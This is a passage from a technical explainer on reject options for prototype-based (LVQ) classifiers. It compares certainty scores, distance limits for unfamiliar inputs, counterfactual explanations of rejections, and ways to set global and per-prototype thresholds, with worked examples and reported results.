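Suppose there are three classes and the pairwise estimates are 0.8 for class 1 against class 2, 0.9 for class 1 against class 3, and 0.6 for class 2 against class 3. The formula gives 0.735, 0.176 and 0.087. These add up to 0.998 because the three estimates come from separate models and aren't quite consistent. Rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the highest probability 0.736, which the classifier compares with the threshold.

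The S-shaped function puts RelSim on a meaningful scale, but it can't restore information that RelSim lacks. In the two-prototype example, a function fitted to give 0.5 on the border and the correct 0.73 for a RelSim of 0.80 gives 0.60 at 5, where the true value is 0.58. At the prototype itself, it gives 0.78 instead of 0.88. This is its maximum, because RelSim can't exceed 1, so a threshold of 0.85 would reject every input, including ones that should be labelled.

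The number of models grows quickly with the number of classes. Seven classes require 21 models, and the 20 objects in Coil require 190. With one prototype per class in each model, the classifier for Coil would compute 380 distances per input, while an ordinary LVQ model computes 20.

Brinkrolf and Hammer found that explicit probabilities often gave better results than a standard LVQ model with a heuristic score, but that learning the distance measure removed this advantage. This fits Fischer's results, in which RelSim did best with GMLVQ. Brinkrolf and Hammer also combined the probabilities of several measurements over a short time, which helped when a single measurement was unclear. Probabilities suit this because there are established rules for combining them.

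### Choosing a score in practice

RelSim is the natural choice for a GMLVQ model when nothing is known about how serious errors would be or what kind of doubt to expect. Ten years after the first comparisons, Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues still call it the state of the art in *Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification* (2024). The prosemble library uses it as the certainty score for all its supervised prototype models. The library's documentation gives a range from −1 to 1, but the code takes d+ from the winning prototype, so the score never falls below 0 and a negative threshold rejects nothing.

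Dist suits applications where the designer knows how large a sensor's error can be. In the example, if the classifier rejects every input with a Dist below 2, it accepts A only up to 4 and B only from 8. A measurement error smaller than 4 can cause a rejection, but it can't turn one accepted label into the other. Brinkrolf and Hammer (2018), in *Interpretable machine learning with reject option*, derive an explicit bound on the smallest change to an input that alters the classification of an LVQ model with a reject option. With a learned distance measure, the guarantee applies in the stretched and rotated space, so the designer has to translate it back into the sensor's units.

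Dist also makes rejections easy to explain. Artelt and colleagues compute how a rejected input, such as the steroid values in a urine sample, would have to change for the classifier to accept it. For Dist, this means solving one linear optimisation problem per prototype, which is fast. RelSim leads to quadratic problems that are still manageable. The pairwise probabilities lead to problems without a convenient structure, which require a general solver or an approximation.

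Conf and the pairwise probabilities are the only scores here that a designer can compare directly with Chow's threshold of 1 − b, but only after checking them against labelled data. If estimates of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, the designer doesn't have to search for a new threshold when the costs change. These scores are less convenient when the model keeps learning. RelSim, Dist and −d+ depend only on the prototypes and the distance measure, so they reflect every update immediately. Fischer points out that refitting the support vector machine's score requires the stored training data, and the same is true of the S-shaped functions in the pairwise method.

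Whether −d+ is worth using, alone or in Comb, depends on how often the system will meet unfamiliar inputs. Fischer suspects that her data sets contained few of them, and expects −d+ to be more useful where the data change during operation. Her results therefore give little reason to add a second threshold on data like hers, but they can't show whether a system in a vehicle or a clinic should have one.

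## Telling unfamiliar inputs from borderline ones

In the two-prototype example, class A's prototype is at 0 and class B's is at 12. An input at −36 is three times as far from A's prototype as the two prototypes are from each other. If all the training data for A lay within a few units of 0, the data give no grounds for labelling this input. Yet Conf is above 0.99999 (with σ = 6), and Dist is 42, compared with 6 for an input exactly on A's prototype, so any usable threshold on Conf or Dist accepts the label. RelSim is only 0.28, so a RelSim threshold above that value would reject the input.

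### Why class probabilities fail far from the data

Conf depends only on the ratio between the classes' densities. At −36, the bell curve around A's prototype has a density of about 10⁻⁹ and the one around B's about 10⁻¹⁵, so the model would almost never generate such an input from either class. But A's density is still about 1.2 million times B's, so Conf is high. Each further unit away from B multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.4, so Conf keeps rising as the input becomes less familiar. Checking the probabilities against labelled data doesn't reveal the problem, because ordinary test data contain no inputs near −36.

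The missing information is the total density, summed over both classes. In the example it is 0.040 on the border, 0.038 at A's prototype and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at −36. The model divides each class's density by this total to get class probabilities, so the probabilities do not show how large the total was. Dubuisson and Masson (1993), in *A statistical decision rule with incomplete knowledge about classes*, proposed a separate test that rejects an input when the total density is below a threshold. They called this distance rejection, in contrast to the ambiguity rejection of Chow's rule. Neither test can replace the other. In the example, the total density is higher on the border than at A's prototype, so a density threshold that accepts the prototype also accepts the most ambiguous input.

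A density threshold is hard to choose because the density changes with the units and the number of measurements, and a designer can't tell from a value such as 10⁻⁴ how many ordinary inputs it will reject. Landgrebe (2007), in *Operating Characteristics for the Design and Optimisation of Classification Systems*, credits a similar objection to Muzzolini, Yang and Pierson. They used covariances (how widely the measurements vary, and how they vary together) to compute the probability that an input belongs to any of the known classes, so the threshold sets how well an input must fit those classes.

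Both versions need a good model of the density. RSLVQ doesn't provide one, and Fischer and colleagues note that Gaussian mixtures are hard to estimate reliably when each input has many measurements. Distances to prototypes take less computation, and the classifier already calculates them.

### The region that RelSim accepts

The condition RelSim ≥ θ rearranges to

d− ≥ k · d+, with k = (1 + θ) / (1 − θ)

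At θ = 0.6, k is 4, so the classifier accepts the label A only where the squared distance to B's prototype is at least four times the squared distance to A's. In plain distance, B's prototype must be at least twice as far away as A's. The accepted range therefore runs from −12, which is 12 away from A's prototype and 24 away from B's, to 4, which is 4 away from A's and 8 away from B's. At θ = 0.8, B's prototype must be at least three times as far away as A's, and the accepted range runs only from −6 to 3.

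With more than one measurement, writing out both squared distances and completing the square gives a ball. If g is the gap between the prototypes, then

radius = g · √(1 − θ²) / (2θ)

and the centre lies behind the winning prototype, on the side away from the other class, at a distance of g(1 − θ)/(2θ). At θ = 0.6, A's ball has its centre at −4 and a radius of 8. Fischer had noticed the circular contour lines of RelSim on a plot, and Brinkrolf and colleagues give the closed form. With several prototypes, the condition must hold against every prototype of another class, so each prototype accepts the overlap of several balls.

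Every threshold above 0 therefore rejects inputs that are far enough away, but the distance required can be very large. RelSim falls slowly at large distances, where it is roughly the gap divided by the distance. A designer who expects mainly borderline errors might choose a threshold of 0.1, which near the border rejects only the inputs between about 5.7 and 6.3. On the other side of A's prototype, it accepts everything down to about −114.

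A learned distance changes the shape of the region. In GMLVQ, the region is a ball only in the stretched and rotated space. In the original measurements it is an ellipsoid, long in the directions that the matrix weights lightly. A measurement with no weight can take any value without affecting the score. Similarly, when a neural network supplies the measurements, differences between inputs that the learned features don't preserve have no effect on RelSim.

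In LGMLVQ the accepted region may be unbounded. Suppose, in the example, A's prototype multiplies squared distances by 1 and B's by 9. As an input moves away in either direction, RelSim approaches (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A threshold of 0.6 then accepts the label A both at −1,000 and at 1,000, which is on B's side. The protection against distant inputs depends on all prototypes sharing one distance measure, so a designer who switches from GMLVQ to LGMLVQ for its accuracy can lose that protection.

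### A limit on the distance itself

RelSim measures distance relative to the gap between the prototypes, which doesn't depend on how widely a class spreads. Suppose that A's data form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An input at −6 is six standard deviations out, where almost no member of the class would lie, but its RelSim is 0.80. Better separation of the known classes makes the classifier accept more unfamiliar inputs. If B's prototype were at 120 instead of 12, a threshold of 0.8 would accept inputs from −60 to 30 as A.

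An absolute limit on d+ repairs this. The classifier rejects an input if its distance to the nearest prototype exceeds a limit, whatever the distance to the other classes. To set a limit for each prototype, the designer

- collects labelled inputs that the model did not train on and assigns each to its nearest prototype,
- keeps those with the correct label and sorts them by d+,
- sets the prototype's limit at the distance below which, say, 99% of them lie.

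For class A, the limit on the squared distance is about 6.6, so the classifier accepts only inputs between −2.6 and 2.6 as A. If B's data have a standard deviation of 3, B's limit is about 60. A single limit can't work for both classes, because a limit of 60 would accept inputs as low as −7.7 as A, while a limit of 6.6 would reject 39% of B's ordinary inputs. Fischer's experiments used a common threshold for the score −d+, which may have contributed to the score's poor results.

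| Rule | Inputs that get the label A |
|---|---|
| Conf ≥ 0.73 (σ = 6) | everything below 3 |
| Dist ≥ 3 | everything below 3 |
| RelSim ≥ 0.8 | −6 to 3 |
| RelSim ≥ 0.8 and d+ ≤ 6.6 | −2.6 to 2.6 |

The limit's accuracy depends on the sample used to set it. With 50 inputs in a cell, a 99% limit depends on the single most distant one. If the designer sets the limit at that input's distance, the next ordinary input has a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of lying beyond it.

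The position of the prototype matters too, because LVQ training may place it to one side of its class. If A's data were centred at −2 and the prototype stayed at 0, the limit would have to reach 4.6 units to cover the far side of the class. It would then accept inputs up to 4.6 on the near side, where A has no data. Measuring the distance from the average of the inputs in the cell avoids this, but requires storing one more point per prototype. Fischer and colleagues also describe an outlier detector that keeps a random sample of the training data and scores a new input by its smallest distance to that sample. The sampled points lie where the data are, which LVQ prototypes may not. They report that the detector outperformed established methods in both speed and accuracy.

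A limit on the total distance can miss a fault in one sensor. With 32 independent sensor readings, each with a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary input has a squared distance of about 32 from the class centre, and the 99% limit is about 53. If one reading is off by 4 standard deviations, it adds 16 to the roughly 31 from the others. The total of about 47 is under the limit, so the classifier usually accepts the input. Separate range checks on each sensor would catch this fault.

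### Influence fields and distance ratios

*A Neural Model for Category Learning* (Reilly, Cooper and Elbaum, 1982) introduced restricted Coulomb energy networks, which build distance limits into the classifier. Each prototype has an influence field, a ball with its own radius. An input gets a label if it lies only in fields of one class. The network reports an input as ambiguous if it lies in fields of different classes and as unidentified if it lies in no field, so the user learns the reason for a rejection without extra computation.

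Training starts without any prototypes. When a training input lies outside all fields of its own class, it becomes a new prototype with a large preset radius. When an input falls into a field of the wrong class, training shrinks that field until the input lies outside. Because fields shrink only when they contain inputs from another class, a prototype with no such inputs nearby can keep the preset radius however tightly its own class is packed. RelSim has much the same weakness, which a limit taken from the class's own distances avoids.

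Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs when some of them belong to classes that were absent from training. For this task, Mendes Júnior and colleagues (2017), in *Nearest neighbors distance ratio open-set classifier*, divide the distance to the nearest training point by the distance to the nearest training point of another class, and reject the input if the ratio R is above a threshold. This is RelSim on a different scale. With plain distances in R and squared ones in RelSim,

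RelSim = (1 − R²) / (1 + R²)

so a ratio limit of 0.5 is the same as a RelSim threshold of 0.6. The difference is that the open-set rule keeps every training point instead of a few prototypes. It does not thereby learn the spread of a class. If A's nearest training point is at −2 and B's at 9, an input at −6 has a ratio of 4/15, or 0.27, and the rule accepts it.

### What the protection costs

A limit on distance also rejects ordinary inputs, and a tighter limit rejects more of them. Landgrebe, Tax and colleagues (2006), in *The interaction between classification and rejection performance for distance-based reject-option classifiers*, studied this trade-off for a well-sampled target class, a known class of other inputs, and an unseen class that appears only after training. Their classifier labels an input as a target if it passes two thresholds, one on the comparison with the known other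 class and one on the target class's density. Nobody knows where an unseen class will appear, so they assumed it was equally likely to appear anywhere around the target class. The share of unseen inputs that the classifier accepts then depends on the size of the region it labels as target.

In a one-dimensional example, even a loose density threshold in the tails of the target class cut this share sharply while rejecting few genuine targets. Raising the threshold further rejected more and more of them.

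A two-dimensional simulation compared three models by the average of three error rates: targets missed, known other inputs accepted, and unseen inputs accepted.

| Model | No density threshold | Density threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.353 | 0.197 |
| Quadratic | 0.420 | 0.116 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.404 | 0.087 |

The linear model did best without the density threshold but worst with it. The mixture fitted the known classes closely, but its boundary enclosed only the known non-target class, so the rest of the space was assigned to the target class. A designer who picks a model by its accuracy on known classes can therefore pick one that depends heavily on the extra threshold. The gain from the threshold depends on the scoring. Unseen inputs account for a third of each average, so a system that rarely receives them would gain less.

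The group then used real data on speech sounds, handwritten digits and satellite images, and withheld whole classes or clusters from training. Landgrebe reports that the density threshold lowered the error on target inputs and withheld classes by 10 to 30 percentage points for nine of the twelve models. The most relevant exception is the nearest-mean classifier, a prototype classifier whose single prototype for each class is the class average. Its error rose by 1.8 points on the digits and 1.6 on the satellite images. Low thresholds rejected nothing, and thresholds high enough to reject unseen inputs also rejected too many targets.

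Three other models gained 28 to 30 points on the same digits after the same reduction to one dimension, so the reduction can't explain the failure. A more likely cause is that class averages alone don't show how widely each class spreads. Separate limits for each prototype would add that information, but the experiments didn't include them. The description of the digit data also puts two of the digits in more than one group, so the exact split is unclear.

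Another exception concerns learned distances. A quadratic model of the speech sounds gained 22 points with all five measurements but nothing after they were reduced to three dimensions, presumably because the reduction removed differences that set the unseen sounds apart. GMLVQ has the same risk because training weights the measurements by how well they separate the known classes, and an unknown class may differ in measurements that receive little weight. One remedy is to choose the label with the learned distance and apply the limit to a distance over all measurements.

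Later theory also supports using two separate scores. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, 2023) formulates the problem in three ways, one with costs and two with bounds on error measures, and shows that all three lead to the same class of optimal strategies. The practical methods built on this result combine a score that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with a score that predicts wrong labels. Comb, which pairs −d+ with Dist, has the same structure.

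### Sorting the rejections

When a classifier rejects with RelSim alone, the user doesn't learn whether the input was borderline or unfamiliar, which can matter to a physician. Steroid values between the benign and malignant patterns suggest a different kind of test, while values unlike either pattern may come from a measurement error, in which case the laboratory should repeat the test. Brinkrolf and colleagues therefore sort RelSim's rejections afterward. They call doubt about borderline inputs aleatoric (it comes from unclear data) and doubt about unfamiliar inputs epistemic (it comes from missing knowledge).

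They first define what it means for an input to lie between two classes. The region between the classes should contain the straight line from one prototype to the other, and it should be convex, so that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. It should also stay within the convex hull of the two acceptance balls (the shape enclosed by a sheet stretched tightly around both) and include all of the border inside that hull. The smallest such region is a double cone whose tips are the two prototypes. The two cones meet in a disc on the border, which has the same radius r as the acceptance balls.

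A rejected input is borderline if it lies inside the double cone and unfamiliar otherwise. Let s be how far the input lies from the winning prototype in the direction of the other prototype, and h its sideways distance from the line through both. The input is borderline if

h < 2rs / g

(The published formula omits the division by g, which is correct only when the prototypes are 1 apart.)

Suppose the example has a second measurement, which is 0 for both prototypes. At θ = 0.8, r is 4.5, and the condition becomes h < 0.75s. The classifier rejects an input at (5, 2), and the rule counts it as borderline because 2 is less than 3.75. Rejected inputs at (5, 4.5) and at (−8, 0), which is behind A's prototype, count as unfamiliar.

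Whether a rejected input counts as borderline or unfamiliar depends on the threshold. At θ = 0.6 the balls have a radius of 8, the cone is wider, and the rejected input at (5, 4.5) counts as borderline. As θ approaches 1, the cone narrows to a line and nearly every rejection counts as unfamiliar. Like RelSim, the cone does not account for the spread of the classes, because its width depends only on the threshold and the gap. The reason given for a rejection therefore describes the prototypes' geometry, and a designer should check how the reasons change before changing the threshold.

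Brinkrolf and colleagues tested the method with GMLVQ on the 32 steroid markers of the 147 adrenal tumour patients. As they raised the threshold from low values, borderline rejections increased quickly and accuracy on the accepted patients rose too. The first rejections for unfamiliarity appeared at a threshold of about 0.7 and still improved accuracy, but later ones did not. They conclude that the data contain few outliers. The narrowing of the cone could also explain some of the increase in rejections for unfamiliarity at high thresholds, since it turns borderline rejections into unfamiliar ones even if the data stay the same.

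A further experiment altered accepted patients' values in three ways, each repeated 1,000 times: averaging the values of two patients from different classes, replacing some markers with those of a patient from the other class, and adding random noise with standard deviation σ to some markers. The last column of the table shows the remainder, which the classifier still labelled.

| Alteration | Borderline | Unfamiliar | Still accepted |
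|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients averaged, weights 52:48 | 81% | 0.1% | 19% |
| One marker swapped | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| Five markers swapped | 26% | 5% | 69% |
| Noise on five markers, σ = 1 | 11% | 6% | 83% |
| Noise on one marker, σ = 5 | 11% | 18% | 71% |
| Noise on five markers, σ = 5 | 7% | 61% | 32% |

The two kinds of rejection occur where they should. Averaging patients' data produces almost only borderline rejections, and strong noise produces mainly unfamiliar ones. Mild noise more often produces borderline rejections, as expected, since a small change can move an input towards the border but seldom out of the data. The results are weaker evidence that rejection makes the classifier safer. It still labelled about a third of the patients with strong noise on five markers, and 71% of those with strong noise on one marker. These labels aren't necessarily wrong, since the noise may have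 affected markers that hardly matter to the diagnosis.

The effect of noise on a marker followed the weight GMLVQ had given that marker. When Brinkrolf and colleagues left out the learned transformation, noise on any marker mostly produced unfamiliar inputs. This shows the trade-off from the ellipsoid in practice, since the learned distance is insensitive to disturbances that are irrelevant to the known classes, even when they are evidence of something unknown. The tests used only artificial disturbances and included no patients with a third condition.

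The method covers only two classes so far. RelSim compares the nearest prototype with one rival, but an input can lie between three prototypes. Suppose three prototypes of different classes form an equilateral triangle with sides of 12. At θ = 0.9, each double cone has a radius of 2.9 at its widest, and the centre of the triangle is 3.5 away from each side. The rule would therefore classify an input at the centre as unfamiliar, although it lies between all three classes.

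A designer can sort rejections more simply by setting a separate limit on d+ for each prototype. An input beyond its prototype's limit is unfamiliar, and one within the limit but below the RelSim or Dist threshold is borderline. This works for any number of classes and takes the spread of the data into account. If an input fails both tests, the system should report both reasons.

### The smallest change that would lead to a label

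A reason such as "borderline" doesn't tell the user which measurements caused the rejection. The changes that would lead to acceptance, which Artelt and colleagues compute as counterfactual explanations, answer that question. For a rejected input x, the program looks for the input x′ that

minimises Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, subject to r(x′) ≥ θ

where the sum runs over all measurements. Adding up absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in a few measurements, and this keeps the explanation short.

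For RelSim at θ = 0.8, the rejected input at (5, 2) would get the label A if the first measurement fell to 2.5 and the second stayed at 2. The nearest accepted point by ordinary distance is (2.8, 1.3), which changes both measurements. Brinkrolf and colleagues point out that the nearest point by ordinary distance can be computed directly from the formula for the ball. Finding the nearest point by absolute differences requires an optimiser. The program takes each prototype in turn as the intended winner, finds the smallest change that satisfies the RelSim condition against all prototypes of other classes, and keeps the smallest of these changes.

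The same procedure is faster for Dist because the squared terms cancel. For pairwise probabilities, the approximate method always finds an acceptable input, but the change may not be the smallest. With 20 classes and one prototype per class in each model, it has to solve 380 optimisation problems. In the preprint, Artelt and colleagues also note that it failed on standardised data, which the other methods needed to work.

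They tested GMLVQ models on four data sets, which covered wines, breast cancer, liver fibrosis and chromosomal abnormalities such as trisomy 21. To create rejections with a known cause, they disturbed 30% of the measurements with noise and selected the inputs that the classifier rejected only after the disturbance. They then counted how many of the disturbed measurements the explanation included. Each cell below shows the average number of measurements that an explanation changed, followed by the share of disturbed measurements that it found.

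| Data set (measurements) | RelSim | Dist | Pairwise probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (13) | 5.7 / 100% | 2.8 / 72% | 12.7 / 100% |
| Breast cancer (30) | 12.7 / 99% | 4.2 / 45% | 26.0 / 100% |
| Trisomy 21 (18) | 4.4 / 98% | 2.1 / 63% | 12.6 / 94% |
| Liver fibrosis (12) | 4.1 / 96% | 1.9 / 62% | 11.5 / 75% |

A high share of disturbed measurements found can be misleading, because an explanation that changes every measurement includes all the disturbed ones. The simplest alternative, pointing to the nearest accepted training input, found 100% on all four data sets but changed every measurement on three of them. The high shares for pairwise probabilities mean little for the same reason. RelSim's shares are more informative, since its explanations changed fewer than half of the measurements and still included nearly all the disturbed ones. Dist produced the shortest explanations but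 missed many disturbed measurements. On the breast cancer data, about nine measurements were disturbed, so an explanation that changes four can't include them all.

A short explanation can also mislead by suggesting an input that is itself implausible. Under RelSim at θ = 0.8, the smallest change for an input at −8 moves it to −6. The direction is useful because it points towards the data, which indicates that the input was unfamiliar. But if class A has a standard deviation of 1, −6 is still six standard deviations from its centre. The method requires only that the score accept the new input, and Artelt and colleagues leave the plausibility of that input to other work. They also did not test the explanations on people, and they say that only a user study could show whether a physician or an operator would find them helpful.

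## Setting the thresholds

The threshold for a score such as RelSim has to come from labelled data. Fischer and colleagues show how to find the best single threshold on such data, and how to find a separate one for each prototype.

### One threshold for all inputs

The designer runs the classifier on a set of labelled inputs, sorts them by certainty score and marks each classification as right or wrong. Only the scores of correctly classified inputs are worth trying as thresholds. The classifier rejects inputs that score strictly below the threshold, so a threshold equal to the score of a misclassified input does not reject that input. Raising the threshold to the next score of a correctly classified input rejects the error without adding a false reject. If the highest score belongs to an error, the designer also considers a threshold above every score, which rejects everything.

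Fischer gives an example with 13 inputs, 9 of which have the wrong label. The four correctly labelled inputs score 0.01, 0.5, 0.57 and 0.8. Three errors score between 0.01 and 0.5, one between 0.5 and 0.57, two between 0.57 and 0.8, and three above 0.8. The last two columns of the table give the total loss, where each error counts as 1 and each rejection as b.

| Threshold | False rejects | True rejects | Loss at b = 0.7 | Loss at b = 0.5 |
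|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.57 | 2 | 4 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 6 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| above 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

If b is 0.7, the best threshold is 0.5. If b is 0.5, the classifier should reject all 13 inputs, which is reasonable where most labels are wrong. The thresholds 0.57 and 0.8 are not the best for any value of b, so they are useful only to a designer who has no value for b and instead limits false rejects to two or three.

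Fischer and colleagues compute the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs that no other threshold beats, because they don't assume that the designer knows b. A threshold drops out if another gives at least as many true rejects with no more false ones, and is strictly better on one count. All five thresholds in the table are on the front. If two correctly labelled inputs had followed each other in the sorted list, moving the threshold from the first to the second would have added a false reject and no true one, so the higher threshold would have dropped out. Sorting N inputs takes on the order of N log N steps and the counting takes one pass, so the method is practical even for large data sets.

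### Tight and loose clusters

A single threshold works well only if a given score means about the same thing everywhere. To show what happens otherwise, Fischer and colleagues built an artificial data set called the pearl necklace. Its five classes lie in a row, and each is a round, two-dimensional bell curve whose width differs greatly from the others.

| Class | Position of the centre | Standard deviation |
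|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 44 | 20 |
| 3 | 85 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 7 |
| 5 | 136 | 11 |

Suppose each prototype sits at the centre of its class and the designer sets a RelSim threshold of 0.8. As before, the nearest prototype of another class must then be at least three times as far away as the winner. Class 2 has neighbours about 42 away on both sides, so its accepted region extends only about 10 towards each neighbour, or half a standard deviation. The classifier labels about 16% of the class, although without rejection it would label about 70% of it correctly.

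For class 3, the same threshold is too lenient. The accepted region extends 3.75 (7.5 standard deviations) towards class 4, so it contains all of class 3 and a lot of empty space around it. Inputs from classes 2 and 4 that fall in this space get the label 3. A threshold of 0.98 would shrink the region to about a fourteenth of its area and accept about 99% of class 3, but it would accept only about 2% of class 2.

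This happens because RelSim, as noted earlier, ignores how widely a class spreads. Conf from RSLVQ has a similar problem here because the model uses a single width σ for all five classes.

### Sharing out the false rejects

The remedy is to give each Voronoi cell its own threshold. If prototype j is closest to the input, the classifier compares the score with θⱼ. With one prototype per class, these are the class-wise thresholds of Fumera and colleagues. The designer can also set different thresholds within a class if it has several prototypes.

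The designer finds the candidate thresholds within each cell by sorting, as before, and then decides how many false rejects each cell should have. Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with three cells. Each entry in the table is the number of true rejects a cell yields for a given number of false rejects.

| False rejects in the cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rejects in cell 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
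| True rejects in cell 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | – |
| True rejects in cell 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

With no false rejects, the three cells catch 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 errors. Suppose the designer accepts three false rejects. Allowing one in each cell catches 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 errors, while allowing all three in cell 3 catches 3 + 2 + 20 = 25. Each threshold in the even split is the best for its cell with one false reject, so optimising each cell separately is not enough.

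The problem disappears if the designer knows b, the loss for a reject. A true reject reduces the total loss by 1 − b, and a false reject increases it by b. The total loss is a sum over the cells, so the designer can minimise it in each cell separately. At b = 0.75, the loss is lowest with no false rejects in cells 1 and 2 and three in cell 3. The designer needs to choose the thresholds jointly only when the cells share a limit on false rejects.

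This scheme counts all errors alike, but separate thresholds also allow errors to be weighted. With two classes, each cell contains only one kind of error. For the vehicle deciding whether the path is clear, errors in a "clear" cell are missed obstacles and errors in a "brake" cell are false alarms. The designer can therefore multiply the number of true rejects in each cell by a weight for how serious the prevented errors are. If errors in cell 1 of the numerical example were five times as serious as the others, all three false rejects should go to cell 1. The weighted total of prevented errors would then be 45 + 2 + 1 = 48, compared with 15 + 2 + 20 = 37 if they all went to cell 3. Without such weights, the optimisation may use the whole allowance of false rejects on harmless errors because they are easier to catch.

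### The exact method

The example has 4 · 3 · 4 = 48 combinations of thresholds, few enough to try them all. The Image Segmentation data, with seven cells and about 300 training inputs in each, have about 10¹⁷. Fischer and colleagues therefore use dynamic programming, which builds the solution of a large problem from the solutions of smaller ones. The program adds the cells one at a time. Let eⱼ(i) be the number of true rejects in cell j with i false rejects, and let Fⱼ(n) be the highest number of true rejects that the first j cells can reach with n false rejects between them. In a slightly simplified notation, the recursion is

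Fⱼ(n) = max [ Fⱼ₋₁(n − i) + eⱼ(i) ], taken over all possible i

It works because, whatever share i the new cell takes, the earlier cells should make the best use of the remaining n − i, which the program has already computed. The results for the example are as follows.

| False rejects in total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | – | – | – | – | – |
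| Cells 1 and 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 15 | – | – | – |
| All three cells | 6 | 7 | 15 | 25 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 32 | 35 |

With six false rejects to allocate, the best choice is to give three to cell 3, which then catches 20 errors. The other two cells share the remaining three and catch 11 errors, for a total of 31. The program then traces its choices backwards to recover the thresholds. The 11 errors came from allocating three false rejects to cell 1 and none to cell 2, so the full allocation is 3, 0 and 3 for cells 1, 2 and 3.

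In her thesis, Fischer identifies this as a multiple-choice knapsack problem, where the task is to pick exactly one item from each of several groups to get the highest total value for a given total weight. Here the groups are the cells, the items are the thresholds, the weight is the number of false rejects and the value is the number of true rejects. Knapsack problems can be hard when the weights are large, but these weights are counts of inputs and can't exceed the size of the data set.

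### A faster approximation

A greedy method starts from the thresholds that cause no false rejects and repeatedly raises whichever threshold brings the largest gain. The simplest version compares only the gains from the next false reject. In the example, the first false reject brings one more true reject in any of the three cells, so the choice is arbitrary. If the method chooses cell 1, the next two gains there are 2 and 3, while the other cells still offer 1, so it stays in cell 1. After three false rejects, it has caught 12 errors instead of 25. It never reaches the gains of 8 and 10 in cell 3 because they come after a first step that looks no better than the others.

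Fischer and colleagues add two kinds of look-ahead. At each step, the program also checks what it would gain by moving all the false rejects so far, plus one more, into a single cell. If several cells tie for the best next gain, it compares the gains over two steps, then three, until one cell is ahead. In the example, there is a tie at the start, so the program compares the gains for two false rejects (3, 4 and 9) and chooses cell 3.

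With this look-ahead, the greedy method finds the best result for two, three, five, seven and eight false rejects. It skips one and four because of ties. At six, it catches 30 errors, while the exact method catches 31. At five, the greedy method had allowed two false rejects in cell 2 and three in cell 3. The best solution for six keeps the three in cell 3, but allows none in cell 2 and three in cell 1. The greedy method can't make this change because it only revises earlier choices when a single cell would do better alone.

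If the gains within each cell never increased from one false reject to the next, even the simplest greedy method would be optimal. A good certainty score tends to produce this pattern, because it puts most errors at the low end of the ranking, where a rising threshold reaches them first. This is probably why the two methods hardly differ on real data. Fischer compared their accuracy-reject curves on the training data, and the mean squared difference was below 0.0015 in all experiments. In all but two, it was below 0.000021, which corresponds to a typical difference of less than half a percentage point in accuracy. The visible differences were on the Tecator and Haberman data, mainly where the classifier rejected most inputs.

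The number of steps in the exact method grows with the square of the number of inputs. For Image Segmentation, with about 2,000 training inputs, it takes about 4 million steps, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. With a million inputs in seven cells, it would take about a trillion steps, while the greedy method would take about 7 million after sorting the scores. Besides the sorted scores, the greedy method stores only one number per cell, whereas the exact method stores a table with an entry for each combination of cell and possible number of false rejects.

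A designer who sets thresholds once, from a few thousand labelled inputs, has little reason to use the greedy approximation. It is more useful for very large data sets or for a classifier that keeps learning, because the scores around a prototype change when it moves and the thresholds then need to be set again. Fischer and colleagues tested only fixed models and left continual learning to later work.

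### Global and local thresholds compared

Fischer and colleagues compared a single global threshold with local thresholds, one for each cell, in ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. They used Conf with RSLVQ and RelSim with GMLVQ and LGMLVQ, with one prototype per class. The baseline was again a support vector machine with Platt's method. They set the local thresholds with the greedy method on the training data and drew the curves from the test data.

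On the artificial data with two overlapping clusters, local and global thresholds gave nearly the same curves for all three LVQ models. On the pearl necklace, local thresholds greatly improved RSLVQ and GMLVQ, although neither reached the best possible curve, which Fischer and colleagues computed from the known distribution. LGMLVQ reached that curve even with a single global threshold. Its separate distance measures can stretch the space around a tight cluster and shrink it around a loose one, so a given score means roughly the same in every cell.

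Fischer and colleagues designed the pearl necklace data set to show the advantage of local thresholds, so it isn't evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. The real data are better evidence of that.

| Data set | Accuracy and rejection | Effect of local thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Image Segmentation | Support vector machine 97% and LGMLVQ 95% without rejection; LGMLVQ gains 3 points if it rejects 10% | clear gain for RSLVQ and GMLVQ |
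| Tecator | GMLVQ rises from about 92% to 94% if it rejects 10% | slight gain for GMLVQ |
| Coil | GMLVQ reaches 100% with less than 10% rejected, LGMLVQ with less than 2% | clear gain for RSLVQ |
| Haberman | LVQ models match the support vector machine up to 25% rejected; GMLVQ and LGMLVQ do better beyond that | overfitting above 80% rejected |
| Adrenal tumours | GMLVQ with local thresholds is comparable to the support vector machine | none up to 10% rejected, a gain beyond that |

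The gains in accuracy make rejection look better than it is, because most of the rejected inputs would have been classified correctly. On Image Segmentation, LGMLVQ mislabels about 5 of 100 inputs without rejection. After it rejects 10, about 1.8 errors remain among the other 90, so roughly 3 of the 10 rejections were true rejects and 7 were false. This reduces the total loss only if the loss from a rejection is less than about a third of the loss from an error. For GMLVQ on Tecator, the same calculation gives about a quarter.

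The result on Coil also needs caution, because cross-validation splits the photographs at random. Most test images therefore have a nearly identical neighbour in the training data, taken from an angle only 5 degrees away. An accuracy of 100% with 2% rejected is impressive for such images, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new object or different lighting.

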